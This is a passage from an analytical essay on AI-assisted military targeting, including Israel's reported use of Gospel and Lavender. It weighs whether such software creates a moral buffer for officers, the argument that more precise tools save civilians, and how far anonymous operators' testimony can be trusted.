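It's unclear from the quotation whether he meant that software kept grief out of the choice of targets, which sounds like an improvement, or that grieving people found it easier to kill when the choice didn't feel like theirs. If he meant the second, their motive was anger, and the moral buffer let them act on it without feeling vengeful.

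Revenge explains another source's remark less well. He said that when an attack is averted, "you don't care", and go on to the next target, because the system never runs out of them. A man who wants revenge would presumably care if his enemy got away. His indifference sounds more like the routine that Renic and Schwarz describe, though he is only one source.

Dates and personnel records could help distinguish between the explanations. If anger drove approvals, officers should have approved more in the first weeks and after losing someone, whether or not they used software. If the tool distanced them, approvals should have risen after their unit adopted it, including among officers who had lost nobody.

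### Whether detachment is bad

Defenders of military AI think that war already involves too much emotion. Renic and Schwarz quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wants machines without emotions that "cloud their judgment". Frightened or angry soldiers have killed many civilians, and a calm officer with a reliable list of targets might kill fewer.

An officer who has slept well, is in no danger and has time to read the file can be calm without a moral buffer. Remote work can provide all three conditions. It is hard to see how adding a moral buffer would improve his judgment about whether to kill someone.

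Distance might improve decisions in one situation, when an officer is so horrified by an earlier mistake that he now rejects every target, including a launcher about to fire at a town. But he also needs rest and perhaps another job, and it would be odd to design everyone's display around his condition. Filler adds that the burden of killing holds people back, so a force that no longer feels it may use violence too readily. This is plausible, but guilt can come too late to restrain anyone, and Filler doesn't show how much it restrains people.

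### The case for using the tools

The best argument for these tools is that they may save lives. Renic and Schwarz, who oppose autonomous weapons, cite research attributing close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. If software had prevented half of those mistakes and nothing else had changed, nearly a quarter of the casualties would not have happened. A commander who refused such software to keep his officers morally engaged would be accepting civilian deaths that it could have prevented.

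Filler makes the same charge, writing that commanders who reject a more precise tool "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". Ringquist and Thompson, although they worry about deskilling, agree that someone who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence. Filler also argues that software can sharpen accountability, because it can record what information a commander had and which options he rejected much better than human memory can.

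Davidovic goes further and asks why a person should confirm each target if the system works as well without that check. Suppose a soldier shoots a man who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a base. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between this and telling a defence system to fire at anyone who fits that description, provided the information is equally good. If a human check makes the system safer, she wants to keep it. Otherwise, she thinks it may only give an appearance of control and distract people from better safeguards.

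Others defend advisory tools because they leave the decision to people. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* notes that the operator still makes the final decision to strike, and that some scholars therefore class Gospel as decision support rather than a weapon. Defenders also hope that future software will explain its reasoning and weaknesses, according to a critical account in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* asks whether designers could build moral constraints into the software. A program that reliably excluded houses full of children from its proposed targets would save those children regardless of what the officer felt.

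This is a strong argument, and we should accept it for a tool that really does save civilians. A moral buffer is bad mainly because of what people do under its influence. If an officer feels less responsible but far fewer innocent people die, it would be strange to take the tool away.

A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily lead to fewer wrongful deaths. If an army makes 100 strikes and 20 hit the wrong people, a tool that halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes raises that number to 100. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting but concludes from the evidence that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy. A defence of such tools based on their precision has to rest on how an army actually uses them.

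The commander in Filler's example also faces a harder choice than the charge against him suggests, because the AI is "less proven". He can't know that the tool he is rejecting is more precise until someone has tested it in similar conditions. Filler says elsewhere that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable, which seems right when nobody has done those tests.

An army can accept Cummings's argument and still use the software. It can use a more accurate target list while showing officers who else is in the building, giving them time to look, and letting them reject targets without penalty.

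Davidovic's question is harder. If officers approve everything, removing them would change few strikes and would at least end the pretence that someone is checking. But it would also remove the person who might refuse a strike, so an army should first find out whether officers could catch errors if it gave them a fair chance.

### What operators' testimony can prove

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) discusses the conflicting accounts of Lavender, and RUSI notes that outsiders can't fully check them without access to the systems. Most of what the public knows about the officers' experience therefore comes from a few anonymous people.

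When an operator says that the machine did it, he may be describing how the decision felt or making an excuse. He may also be right that the machine did most of the work, since software produced the list of targets.

Some statements are more believable because they make the speaker look bad. An officer who admits that he spent 20 seconds deciding to bomb a house has little reason to invent it, although he might exaggerate to condemn the army. "That made it easier" is also a poor excuse, because a man who wanted to escape blame would do better to say that he had no choice. An anonymous officer is under less pressure to defend himself in public, but he may still want to justify his actions to himself.

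Such testimony can establish that a moral buffer probably existed for someone, but not how common moral buffers were, because officers who talk to journalists are likely to be unusually troubled by what they did. Colleagues who felt nothing may have seen no reason to talk to one, and those who felt fully responsible and refused targets may have left the unit early. The testimony also can't establish that the software caused an officer's sense of distance, unless the officer did similar work without the software and can compare the two.

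Better interviews would ask about particular strikes instead of the war as a whole. An interviewer could ask an officer to describe a target he rejected, explain why, and say who he thought would be held responsible for the strike if he approved it. The answers would be more useful if someone could check them against the logs.
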